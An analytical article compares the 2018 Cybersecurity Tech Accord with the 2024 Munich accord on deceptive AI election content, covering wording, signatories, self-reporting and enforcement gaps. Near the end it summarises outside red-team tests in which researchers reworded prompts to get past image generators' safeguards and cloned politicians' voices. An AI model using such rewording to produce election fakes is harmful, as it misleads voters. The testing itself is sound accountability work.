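# The 2018 Cybersecurity Tech Accord and the 2024 Munich AI Elections Accord: what two voluntary industry pledges achieved

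## How a call for a treaty became a company pledge

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that companies are not legally required to make or contractually bound to keep. On 17 April 2018, 34 technology companies led by Microsoft signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (the 2018 accord), promising to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack innocent people online. On 16 February 2024, 20 companies announced an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Neither accord set a penalty for companies that broke their promises or appointed an outsider to check on them. In May 2024, developers of advanced AI made another voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul.

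The 2018 accord began as half of a larger proposal. In February 2017 Microsoft asked governments for a binding treaty against cyberattacks on civilians and asked the technology industry for matching promises. The companies announced their promises fourteen months later, but governments never opened talks on the treaty.

### What can hold a company to its word

Even when a pledge carries no penalty, customers, staff and investors may turn against a company they catch breaking it. This deterrent works badly when the public cannot tell one company in an industry from another, because the damage then falls on all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces free riding to this shared reputation, since each firm benefits from the industry's good name and leaves the expense of earning it to the rest.

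Fellow members can also expel a company, although competition law often limits how far rivals may go in punishing one another. Regulators can enforce laws against deceptive claims. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements mislead consumers, if those statements were definite enough to be false. Legislators can threaten to pass a law. Companies often sign pledges to show that a law is unnecessary, and that motive weakens once nobody expects one.

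How much these pressures can do depends on the text of the pledge and on what surrounds it. Five questions bring that out:

1. Is the promise specific enough to break?
2. Does it have a date?
3. Must signatories report what they have done?
4. Can an outsider check?
5. What follows a failure?

Almost anything a company does is consistent with a promise to "strive" for better security, so deception law largely doesn't cover such a promise. Reporting is a signatory's own public account of what it did after signing. Verification is a check by someone the signatory does not control, and enforcement is a consequence imposed on a signatory that breaks its promise.

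### A scheme without sanctions: Responsible Care

Few industries publish the numbers researchers need to compare members of such a scheme with similar firms outside it, but the American chemical industry does. In 2000 the management scholars King and Lenox used its records in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to test Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had launched in October 1989.

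An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. According to the policy researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes like this one only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe.

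Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Firms implemented the codes at their own pace. Each sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive, but no third party had to verify it. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the programme's requirements. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Of the five questions, only the one about reporting can be answered with a clear yes.

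King and Lenox took their emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories have had to report by law since 1987. This outside check was possible only because of a statute unrelated to Responsible Care. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

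Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were large firms and well-known ones. Members improved on this score more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year at firm level, roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly change. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which gives each firm its own baseline. Such a model can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

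A second comparison looked at total emissions before and after the launch. Members and non-members cut their emissions at similar rates until 1990. After that, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members, and this difference remained significant when the analysis included fixed effects.

This could have happened without Responsible Care doing any harm. The programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it and so pushed them to improve, or members may have reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in these years. King and Lenox warn against asserting that Responsible Care did harm. The safer conclusion is that they found no sign that membership made firms improve faster.

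It is harder to say whether sanctions would have made the difference, since the study covers only one scheme and that scheme had none. King and Lenox point to American nuclear power, where an industry institute ran a programme that one scholar credits with making reactors much safer. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison at most suggests that sanctions matter. King and Lenox add that an industry is protecting its reputation, so its association can try to improve public perception without fixing the underlying problem. The same applies to any pledge made in response to bad publicity.

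Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the study by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the scheme. He also says effective programmes tend to have campaigners or regulators who can discipline members, and often a third party that checks them.

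### Microsoft's two proposals

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for the treaty on 14 February 2017 at the RSA Conference, an annual security industry gathering in San Francisco. In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), he proposed that governments commit not to direct cyberattacks at the private sector or critical infrastructure, and not to hack to steal intellectual property. They would help companies detect attacks and recover from them. They would also report software flaws to the maker instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. An independent organisation, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, would investigate attacks and publish the evidence of which state was responsible. Smith modelled this organisation on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

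Smith argued that existing rules left a gap, because the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime and state hackers were now attacking them in peacetime. The cables, data centres and phones they attacked were mostly private property, and company engineers were the first to respond. Smith also thought agreement was achievable. In 2015 the United States and China had promised each other not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and government experts from 20 countries had recommended norms for state conduct online.

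He wanted companies to be a "Digital Switzerland", neutral between governments and committed to "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". A companion policy paper, Microsoft's *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace*, proposed six objectives for an industry agreement. Companies would refuse to help any government attack any customer anywhere, or undermine mass-market products. They would issue security patches to all users at the same time. They would defend jointly against attacks, help governments respond to them, and coordinate the handling of software flaws. They would not trade in flaws for offensive use.

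Some of the draft's commitments are specific enough that a violation would be clear. A company would break them by releasing a patch to some people before others, or by selling an undisclosed flaw to an intelligence agency. However, the draft set no dates and did not require companies to report. Microsoft wanted an independent body to expose governments that broke their rules, but proposed nothing comparable for companies.

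In *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, Hurel and Lobato interpret the campaign as an attempt by Microsoft to extend its legitimacy from technical and commercial matters into diplomacy. On this reading, Microsoft stood to gain from being seen to lead the proposals whether or not any government agreed to them, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

### The events of 2017

Smith soon had two attacks to use as examples. In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry spread to computers in some 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. It used a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost to a group that published it, which made it a clear example of the danger of stockpiling such methods. The attack was also awkward for Microsoft, which had patched current versions of Windows in March but released a free public patch for the obsolete Windows XP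 only after the outbreak began. In June NotPetya, malware that used the same method among others, entered through a Ukrainian accounting program and then crippled multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk. The US government later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia's military.

Diplomacy also stalled in June 2017. Since 2004 the United Nations had convened groups of experts from selected governments to discuss state behaviour online. The 2013 and 2015 groups had agreed that international law applies online and had drawn up voluntary norms. The 2016–17 group ended without a report because its members could not agree on how particular areas of law, such as the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict, apply to cyber operations. Hurel and Lobato see that failure as one of the clearest signs that roles were shifting and that actors other than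 states would propose the rules.

Smith had conceded in April that the convention would take time. In November he took the idea to the United Nations in Geneva, where he urged companies to pledge that they would "not help any government attack anyone anywhere", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017). *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a commentary in the Michigan Journal of International Law, had judged the industry pledge perhaps the most likely of his proposals to succeed, since companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can. Five months after the Geneva speech, 34 companies made such a pledge.

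### The objections to a treaty

Russia first proposed a treaty on information security in 1998, long before Microsoft called for a cyber treaty, and has returned to the idea repeatedly. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) lists the reasons most UN members gave for opposing it. Their objections were to Russia's text, and some apply to Smith's proposal more than others.

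One objection is that existing law already covers cyberspace, so a new treaty might cast doubt on older ones, including the Geneva Conventions. Smith answered that those conventions do not adequately cover attacks in peacetime. Few governments have spelled out what existing law requires. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with published positions on the subject. Another objection is that digital tools serve both peaceful and military ends and cannot be classified as weapons. This hardly affects Smith's plan, which mostly restricted what states may attack, not which tools they may have.

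A more serious difficulty is that treaties take a long time. States voted in 2019 to negotiate a separate UN treaty on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted it in 2024. Pavlova and colleagues report that three countries had ratified it by May 2026.

The hardest problem is compliance. States already break binding rules, and powers with strong offensive capabilities have little wish to restrict themselves. Smith wanted independent investigators to address this by making violations public. But exposure is a weak sanction against a government that does not mind being named, and the governments he most needed to bind would have had to consent to the investigators.

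### What became of the treaty

States never negotiated the convention Smith proposed. Instead, they set up a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, to discuss security in the use of information and communications technologies. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, delegations covered threats, voluntary norms, international law and help for poorer countries. They also argued over access after objections to accrediting several outside organisations.

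The forum decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's secretariat welcomed a permanent body but complained in its *Year 8 Report* (2026) that this rule favours agreements weak enough for every state to accept and makes effective policies extremely hard to adopt.

Meanwhile, Russia has continued to promote its own proposed treaty. It submitted a draft in May 2023 and circulated an updated concept in December 2024. The secretariat names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the states advancing the proposal, while Pavlova and colleagues report that Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Assad's Syria backed the 2023 draft and that China called the concept a "good foundation". As of May 2026, Russia had not introduced a resolution to open negotiations, although it would need only a simple majority in the General Assembly.

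The secretariat opposes this treaty, saying it would give governments sweeping powers over the internet, data flows and digital infrastructure. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Trick or Treaty* adds that the treaty risks undermining encryption and weakening cybersecurity. Pavlova and colleagues say the Russian proposal would restrain online content and oblige technology companies to work with states to secure state power. They say it would also rule out "unsubstantiated" accusations against a state, with a standard of proof so high that governments could hide behind it. These critics have a stake in the outcome, since Ashton-Hart heads the 2018 accord and one of their complaints is that the treaty would expose Western technology companies to greater legal liability.

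Even so, the secretariat's position is only partly a reversal. Smith wanted a treaty that would limit what governments may do to private networks and make it easier to name attackers. The Russian proposal, on this account, would extend government control over those networks and make attackers harder to name. But the demand for binding rules is gone, and the secretariat is now drafting a "Blueprint for Global Cyber Stability", a set of priorities that it hopes governments and companies will pursue through partnerships.

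## The 2018 Cybersecurity Tech Accord: what was promised and what was done

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which 34 companies signed in April 2018, is about a page long. It has four principles, with two promises under each, and a short closing paragraph.

Under the first principle, "stronger defense", signatories promise to "strive to protect" all their users and customers from cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motive. They also promise to build products that "prioritize security, privacy, integrity and reliability". Under the second, "no offense", they promise to guard their products against tampering and say they "will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises". The third principle is to give users and developers information and tools, and to support governments and civil society groups that work on security. The fourth is to cooperate with each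 other and with outside researchers, for instance in handling newly discovered flaws. Finally, the companies promise to "report publicly on our progress in achieving these goals".

### Which promises a company could break

A company could do almost anything without breaking a promise to "strive." A promise to "prioritize" security is a little firmer, because a company would break it by putting security behind other aims, but an outsider would have to see the company's internal decisions to know.

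The only flat refusal is the pledge not to help governments attack innocent targets, and its scope depends on what "help" and "innocent" mean. The companies did not say whether selling cloud computing to an intelligence agency or handing over data under a court order counts as help, or who decides which targets are innocent. A ransomware gang presumably isn't innocent, but a foreign telecoms company that also serves an army is harder to classify.

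Microsoft's 2017 draft covered all customers, whether or not they were innocent. The signed text omits the draft's testable promises on simultaneous patches and on trading in security flaws. SecurityWeek described the accord as "Fine Words With No Defined Deliverables" in a headline at the launch.

### Who signed

ITPro's *New Cybersecurity Tech Accord responds to wave of cyber attacks* lists the hardware makers Arm, Cisco, Dell and HPE among the first signatories, along with Facebook, LinkedIn and the security company Trend Micro. Tech Observer adds HP, Nokia, Oracle, VMware, CA Technologies, Symantec, Bitdefender, F-Secure and RSA, and Gizmodo adds Cloudflare and GitHub. Some signatories belonged to the same corporate groups. Microsoft owned LinkedIn, and Dell's parent company controlled VMware and RSA.

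Google, Apple and Amazon did not sign at the launch, so the accord began without two of the three largest cloud providers or the makers of the two main phone operating systems.

Membership grew quickly. MeriTalk reported more than 106 signatories in May 2019 and 144 later. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord then announced 162, but its Year 8 Report gives 150 for 2026, 60% of them in North America. Mergers may account for some of the losses. Broadcom, for example, has bought CA Technologies, VMware and Symantec's corporate business.

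### A promise with a date

In 2019 the group made a promise that outsiders could test. It announced in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Leading by example* that all 111 signatories had committed to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies by the end of the year, and that more than half already had them. Such a policy is a company's published rules for receiving, fixing and announcing security flaws that outsiders report. Without one, a researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, or whether the company will sue. The announcement must date from after 9 May 2019, when MeriTalk's lower count appeared. The group repeated the deadline in the Accord's *The importance of vulnerability disclosure policies*, which said every signatory "will have" a policy in place by then.

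Not all of them met the deadline. In a post that appears to date from 2021, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord announced that 100 companies, two-thirds of its signatories, had a policy and that the rest were working towards one. About 50 companies therefore still had no policy. Some of those 50 had joined after 2019, but even if all 100 policies belonged to the original 111 companies, at least 11 of the original companies had missed the deadline by a year or more, unless they had left the group.

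The wording had changed too. The 2021 post describes the 2019 commitment as having every signatory "work toward" a policy. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's page listing the policies, still uses nearly the same words. Neither page mentions the deadline or that the companies missed it.

The number of members with a policy rose from somewhat more than half of 111 members to 100. It is unclear how much of this rise the accord caused, because some companies probably had a policy before they joined and governments were also pressing for them. A bill in the US Congress, for instance, would have stopped federal agencies from buying connected devices from vendors without one. The promise was easy to keep, and the companies had chosen the subject and the deadline themselves, but about a third of members had not fulfilled it by 2021.

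### The law that followed

European law now covers some of the same ground. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*). From December 2027, the Act is also due to require them to have a vulnerability disclosure policy and enforce it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

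The group had opposed broad reporting duties while legislators were still working on the Act. Ashton-Hart (2023), in *Mandates for extensive vulnerability reporting undermine cybersecurity*, argued that telling governments about unpatched flaws increases the number of people who might leak them, and that some governments might use the flaws themselves. He cited the theft of the US National Security Agency's collection of such flaws. He also worried that reporting would distract engineers while they were fixing a flaw and that less trustworthy governments would copy the rule.

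These objections are serious, but they are weaker once attackers already know of the flaw, which is when the duty to report begins. Ashton-Hart suggested instead that governments encourage disclosure policies, citing the more than 100 on the accord's website, and perhaps require companies to report flaws after fixing them. By then the group had more than 150 members, so the share with a policy had apparently changed little since 2021. He was using a voluntary promise that many members had not yet kept to argue for lighter legislation.

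In March 2026 the group took a milder position, asking OECD governments to align their cybersecurity rules and agree on a common baseline for incident reports.

### What "no offense" now means

Gizmodo interpreted the 2018 promise as a vow never to aid any government in offensive cyberwarfare, which is broader than the text. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord now summarises the principle on its website as "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment". This summary does not mention governments and adds the word "knowingly".

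In March 2023 the group applied the principle to cyber mercenaries, companies that sell tools for breaking into phones and networks, often to governments. Members and other companies agreed on five principles, including countering these firms' use of their products and keeping those products secure. In *Cyber mercenaries*, its 12 August 2026 update to the principles, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord credited companies with dismantling spyware infrastructure and suing some of the worst offenders, but conceded that these efforts had not slowed the market's growth. Many of the detailed commitments apply only "as appropriate" or "where feasible".

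The group also took part in consultations for the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools. In November 2026, the process produced voluntary guidelines for the industry, with American backing (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Human rights groups said the guidelines fell short.

Governments are the harder test of the "no offense" pledge. On 11 August 2026 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord published a statement on the growing use of offensive operations. The group rejected "hack back", in which a company retaliates inside someone else's systems. But it accepted that governments may disrupt attackers' systems where the law clearly allows it, and that companies may give them "lawfully bounded" technical help. It also said that technology companies do not conduct offensive cyber operations.

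A day later, President Trump signed a memorandum that made the distinction matter, as *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* recounts. The memorandum directed the government to set up a programme in which vetted American companies, under federal control, carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. Participants must report on their operations and pass annual reviews, according to Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops*, and the programme was due to start around 11 October.

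A signatory could probably take part under the 2018 text, because the targets are criminals. An operation might still damage innocent companies whose machines the criminals had taken over, and the text does not specify whether the pledge covers accidental damage. The August statement is harder to apply. It would allow technical help to a government operation, but it also says that technology companies do not conduct operations themselves, and the memorandum has them doing so.

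The mercenary principles, updated on the day Trump signed the memorandum, complicate this further. Under one clause, "responsible, risk-based use of AI enabled cyber offensive capabilities" needs safeguards such as testing and human oversight. The clause is in a passage about automated defence, so it may only mean companies attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, but the wording is still odd for a group whose slogan is "no offense".

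In October 2026 the group began a four-part series on the subject. Tan (2026), in *Going on the Offensive*, restated the principle and the group's worries about trust, liability and oversight when companies act as operational arms of the state. A week later Bogaciov (2026), in *Going on the offensive*, wrote that signatories oppose private hack back, and quoted a former NATO official who wants offensive operations left to governments and authorised state institutions. Neither post goes beyond the position the group took in August.

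The third post, which the Cybersecurity Tech Accord lists under 22 October, is titled "Defense Alone Is No Longer Enough". The title may reflect a guest's opinion rather than a change of position, because Tan's outline of the series puts the views of a former NATO cyber leader at this point. There is a clearer change between 2018, when the companies promised not to help governments attack innocent people, and August 2026, when they described a kind of help with government operations that they consider legitimate. The two positions are compatible, but the second allows companies to cooperate with governments much more explicitly.

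### "Stronger defense" and the Exchange Online intrusion

The best evidence about the first principle comes from outside the group and concerns its founder, Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, that used Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online. They forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

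The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the intrusion and reported in April 2024 that it was preventable and that Microsoft's corporate culture had "deprioritized" investment in enterprise security and rigorous risk management. The board was not judging the accord, but the culture it described directly contradicted Microsoft's 2018 promise to deliver products that "prioritize" security.

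The board could reach this conclusion because it questioned Microsoft and compared its practices with those of other cloud providers. It had no power to compel evidence and relied on the company's cooperation. Outsiders relying on Microsoft's own account would have been misled. The board found that the company's public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained the key was inaccurate, and that Microsoft left it uncorrected for months, fixing it only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

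Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the Cyber Safety Review Board's report when he testified to Congress in June 2024, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The company is still a signatory of the Tech Accord. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, which ended their investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies.

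### What the annual reports measure

The companies kept their promise to report publicly, at least in form. The group has published eight annual reports, the latest in June 2026. The Year 8 Report is organized by principle and lists mostly statements, events and replies to consultations. Under "strong defense" it describes a blog series on AI agents, and under capacity building, a UN side event on women in technology careers and a statement about funding for the international catalogue of software flaws. The report is a useful record of lobbying and diplomacy, but it does not show whether signatories kept the four principles, and it has no company-by-company results.

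The secretariat applies a stricter test to governments. In the same report, it cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that countries had changed how they handle hacking tools after signing a Pall Mall code of practice. A similar study of the accord's own signatories would be useful.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's reports contain one number that changes from year to year, the "State of International Cybersecurity Thermometer", launched in 2023. A reading below 0°C means the online world is stable, 0 to 99 means conflict, and 100 or more means extensive cyber warfare. The reading was 101 in the Year Six Report and 95 in 2026, although the group said conditions had worsened. According to a footnote, the secretariat had reassessed the scale because cyber operations had become a regular part of war. Readings from before and after the change therefore cannot be compared. The thermometer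 also measures the group's opinion of conditions online, so it could rise or fall without any signatory doing anything.

### The arguments over signing

Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended the accord in *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (War on the Rocks, 2018). He expected companies to fall short sometimes and to face charges of hypocrisy, but argued that a stated norm was still valuable because it gives others a baseline for judging them. He compared it to the ban on chemical weapons, which governments have violated but which still sets a standard and gives others grounds to act.

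The Exchange Online case partly supports his view, since the accord's wording shows exactly which promise Microsoft's conduct contradicted. But unlike the ban on chemical weapons, which rests on a binding treaty with its own inspectors, the accord only sets a baseline, and others have to check whether signatories meet it.

Maurer also asked about the accord's future, and eight years on some of his questions have answers. He asked whether it would merge with the Charter of Trust, a similar pledge that Siemens and other companies had signed two months earlier, and it has not. He also asked whether it would become a recognised industry effort or depend on individual companies. It now has a secretariat, headed by Ashton-Hart, that speaks for the group in UN debates. In 2023 Ashton-Hart also worked for the consultancy APCO Worldwide.

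Maurer asked how companies would respond when governments violated the commitments. The group issues statements, which is a partial answer, but it is not publicly known whether any signatory has refused a government request because of the accord. He also asked whether companies would rewrite their contracts and terms of service to match their promises, which would have given customers something to enforce. The annual reports do not show whether they did.

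Other critics thought companies should not have made the promise. Defense One's *Hey, Big Tech, Don't Abandon Uncle Sam's Cyber Warriors* (2018) praised most of the accord but called the "no offense" provision dangerously misguided, arguing that it would weaken American deterrence and embolden adversaries. The article treats the provision as a refusal to help with any offensive activity, but the signatories had ruled out only attacks on innocent people and enterprises. Its objection did anticipate American policy. The August 2026 memorandum describes the private sector as a source of "critical offensive cyber advantage" that the government has underused.

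### The same form in 2026

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter on cyber defence. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* includes an early list of 128 signatories, among them Microsoft, Cisco, Dell, Oracle and Arm from the 2018 group. Google and Amazon Web Services, which were absent at the 2018 launch, signed the letter. Apple and Meta, which owns Facebook, are not on that list.

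The signatories warn that AI will soon make attacks more common and more sophisticated, and that defenders have limited time to prepare. As Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, they ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and security companies to test their defences against advanced AI. They also ask AI developers to provide model access, funding and training, and governments to pay to protect essential services that cannot afford to protect themselves.

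Rob Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, agrees with the warning but notes that the letter has no deadlines, sums of money or measurable targets. Many signatories also sell the defences it recommends. He finds one sentence that works like a standard, a request that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. He suggests that customers ask for those figures when they renew a contract. Comparing a vendor's containment time this year and last, for instance, would show whether it had improved.

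This would give the letter some force without a new institution, but only where customers are large enough to insist on an answer. The letter also urges companies to fix weaknesses in their own software. Constantin points out that EU law was about to require much of this. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty took effect fifteen days after the letter appeared.

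## The 2024 Munich accord on AI in elections: what was promised and what was done

The pledge that technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 was narrower than the 2018 accord. It covered only fake media in elections and ran only to the end of the year. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote in 2024. In January, a political consultant had already used an AI clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls discouraging New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary.

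### What the companies promised

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) applies to "Deceptive AI Election Content", defined as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The definition excludes written text, so the accord does not cover a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election. It may not cover a fake photograph of ballots in a dumpster either, since the image shows no candidate or official and contains no voting instructions. The companies also left out models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

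They named seven goals: prevention, provenance (showing where content came from), detection, swift responses to incidents, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. To pursue these goals they committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. Develop technology such as watermarks and signed metadata, and work toward attaching it to realistic AI content.
2. Assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content.
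3. Seek to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect.
5. Share best practices and explore ways to share tools across the industry.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep engaging with civil society groups and academics.
8. Support public awareness.

Most of these steps are hard to break. A platform could miss every fake and still have been "seeking to" detect them, and a developer could have attached no watermark by December and still be "working toward" it. The developer also decides where a watermark is "appropriate". The fourth step covers only fakes that a platform has detected, so a platform that looks less carefully has less to do. The second step is firmer, because a company that never assessed its models would have broken it, but no company promised to publish its assessments. The promises lapsed at the end of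 2024, but nothing had to be finished by then.

Twenty companies signed at the launch, and the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27. At least six of them, including Microsoft, Arm and Trend Micro, were also early signatories of the 2018 accord. Google and Amazon, which did not sign at the 2018 launch, signed the 2024 accord. Apple and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list.

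The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, welcomed the accord but called its promises "entirely unenforceable". It asked each company to report monthly on matters such as staff numbers, risk assessments and the amount of AI content removed. The companies had agreed to "provide transparency" without specifying what they would disclose or how often.

### The companies' own accounts

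In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, told reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). He wrote to the companies that month to ask what they had done. Progress updates appeared on the accord's website in September, and in December the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information.

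The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the answers with the eight commitments and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. A commitment also counted as not met if the company failed to report on it. Commitments that did not apply to a company's products were left out. A company's final rating on each commitment was the best of its three ratings, so one good answer could make up for two missing ones.

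Warner got the most replies, from 22 of the 26 companies his office had contacted (about 85%). About half of the companies posted an update on the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments.

The final ratings in the Brennan Center's evaluation file vary widely. The table gives six companies and the total for all 27:

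| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Arm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| NetApp | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All 27 | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 |

Companies earned a full "met" on 38% of the commitments that applied to them. They did worst on assessing their models and on transparency, two commitments that received six "met" ratings each. The promise to assess models was the firmest in the accord, but 11 of the 21 companies it applied to received "not met".

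These ratings measure what companies reported more than what they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that it accepted every claim as truthful without checking. It gave 65.5% of its "not met" ratings because a company had not submitted a report. NetApp scored zero because it never replied, so its score doesn't show whether it did anything. Microsoft received "not met" on assessing its models because none of its three answers mentioned doing so.

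The ratings could also be generous. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Amazon (2025) described testing its models for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The statement does not mention elections, but the researchers raised Amazon's rating on assessing models from "partly met" to "met" because of it.

Arm designs processors and could not reasonably be expected to moderate fake videos, so half the commitments did not apply to it. Its one "met" was for work on a technical standard for signed metadata. As evidence of cooperation with the industry and engagement with civil society, it told Warner that it was a founding member of the 2018 accord. The researchers gave Arm "partly met" on both because it had not explained what it had done itself. Google and OpenAI likewise cited their signatures on the Seoul commitments. Signing one voluntary pledge does not show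 that a company has kept another, particularly when, as with the 2018 accord, nobody publishes results for each member.

X answered only Warner. It told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but did not describe any method of detecting AI content. X was rated "partly met" on detection based on that answer.

### What outside tests found

Outsiders can test some products without the companies' help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that wants binding rules for AI companies, tried 40 prompts about the US election on four image generators. If a plain request failed, the researchers reworded it up to five times to get around the safeguards. They obtained a realistic, misleading image in 41% of the 160 runs. The rate was 65% for Midjourney, 38% for Microsoft's Image Creator, 35% for Stability AI's DreamStudio and 28% for OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus.

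Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024) noted that Microsoft, Stability AI and OpenAI had just signed the accord. In the researchers' tests, Microsoft's and OpenAI's tools blocked every image of a candidate but made misleading images about voting in 75% and 55% of runs, respectively. Some of those images, such as those showing ballots in a dumpster, may fall outside the accord's definition of deceptive election content.

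This test is weak evidence of whether the signatories kept their commitments, because the Center ran it in February 2024. Some of the runs may predate the signing on 16 February, and the rest came less than two weeks after it. The Center later wrote that it had made all the images after the accord, but its report gives only the month.

In May 2024, after the signing, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested whether six voice-cloning tools would imitate eight politicians making five false statements each, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats. The tools produced a convincing fake in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%.

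ElevenLabs, the only signatory among the six, did best, with 14 failures in 40 attempts. The other five companies failed 179 times in 200. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts to clone American and British politicians but failed in 14 of the 15 attempts involving politicians from the EU, which was about to hold parliamentary elections. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that the company told NPR it recognised "further work to be done". One signatory is too few to show that the accord made the difference, but the test shows that a company could block such fakes when it chose to.

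Tests of labelling came in 2025 and 2026, after the accord expired. They cannot show whether a company kept its promise, but they show how far the labelling technology that signatories promised to develop was reaching users. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried signed metadata identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the metadata or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

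In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

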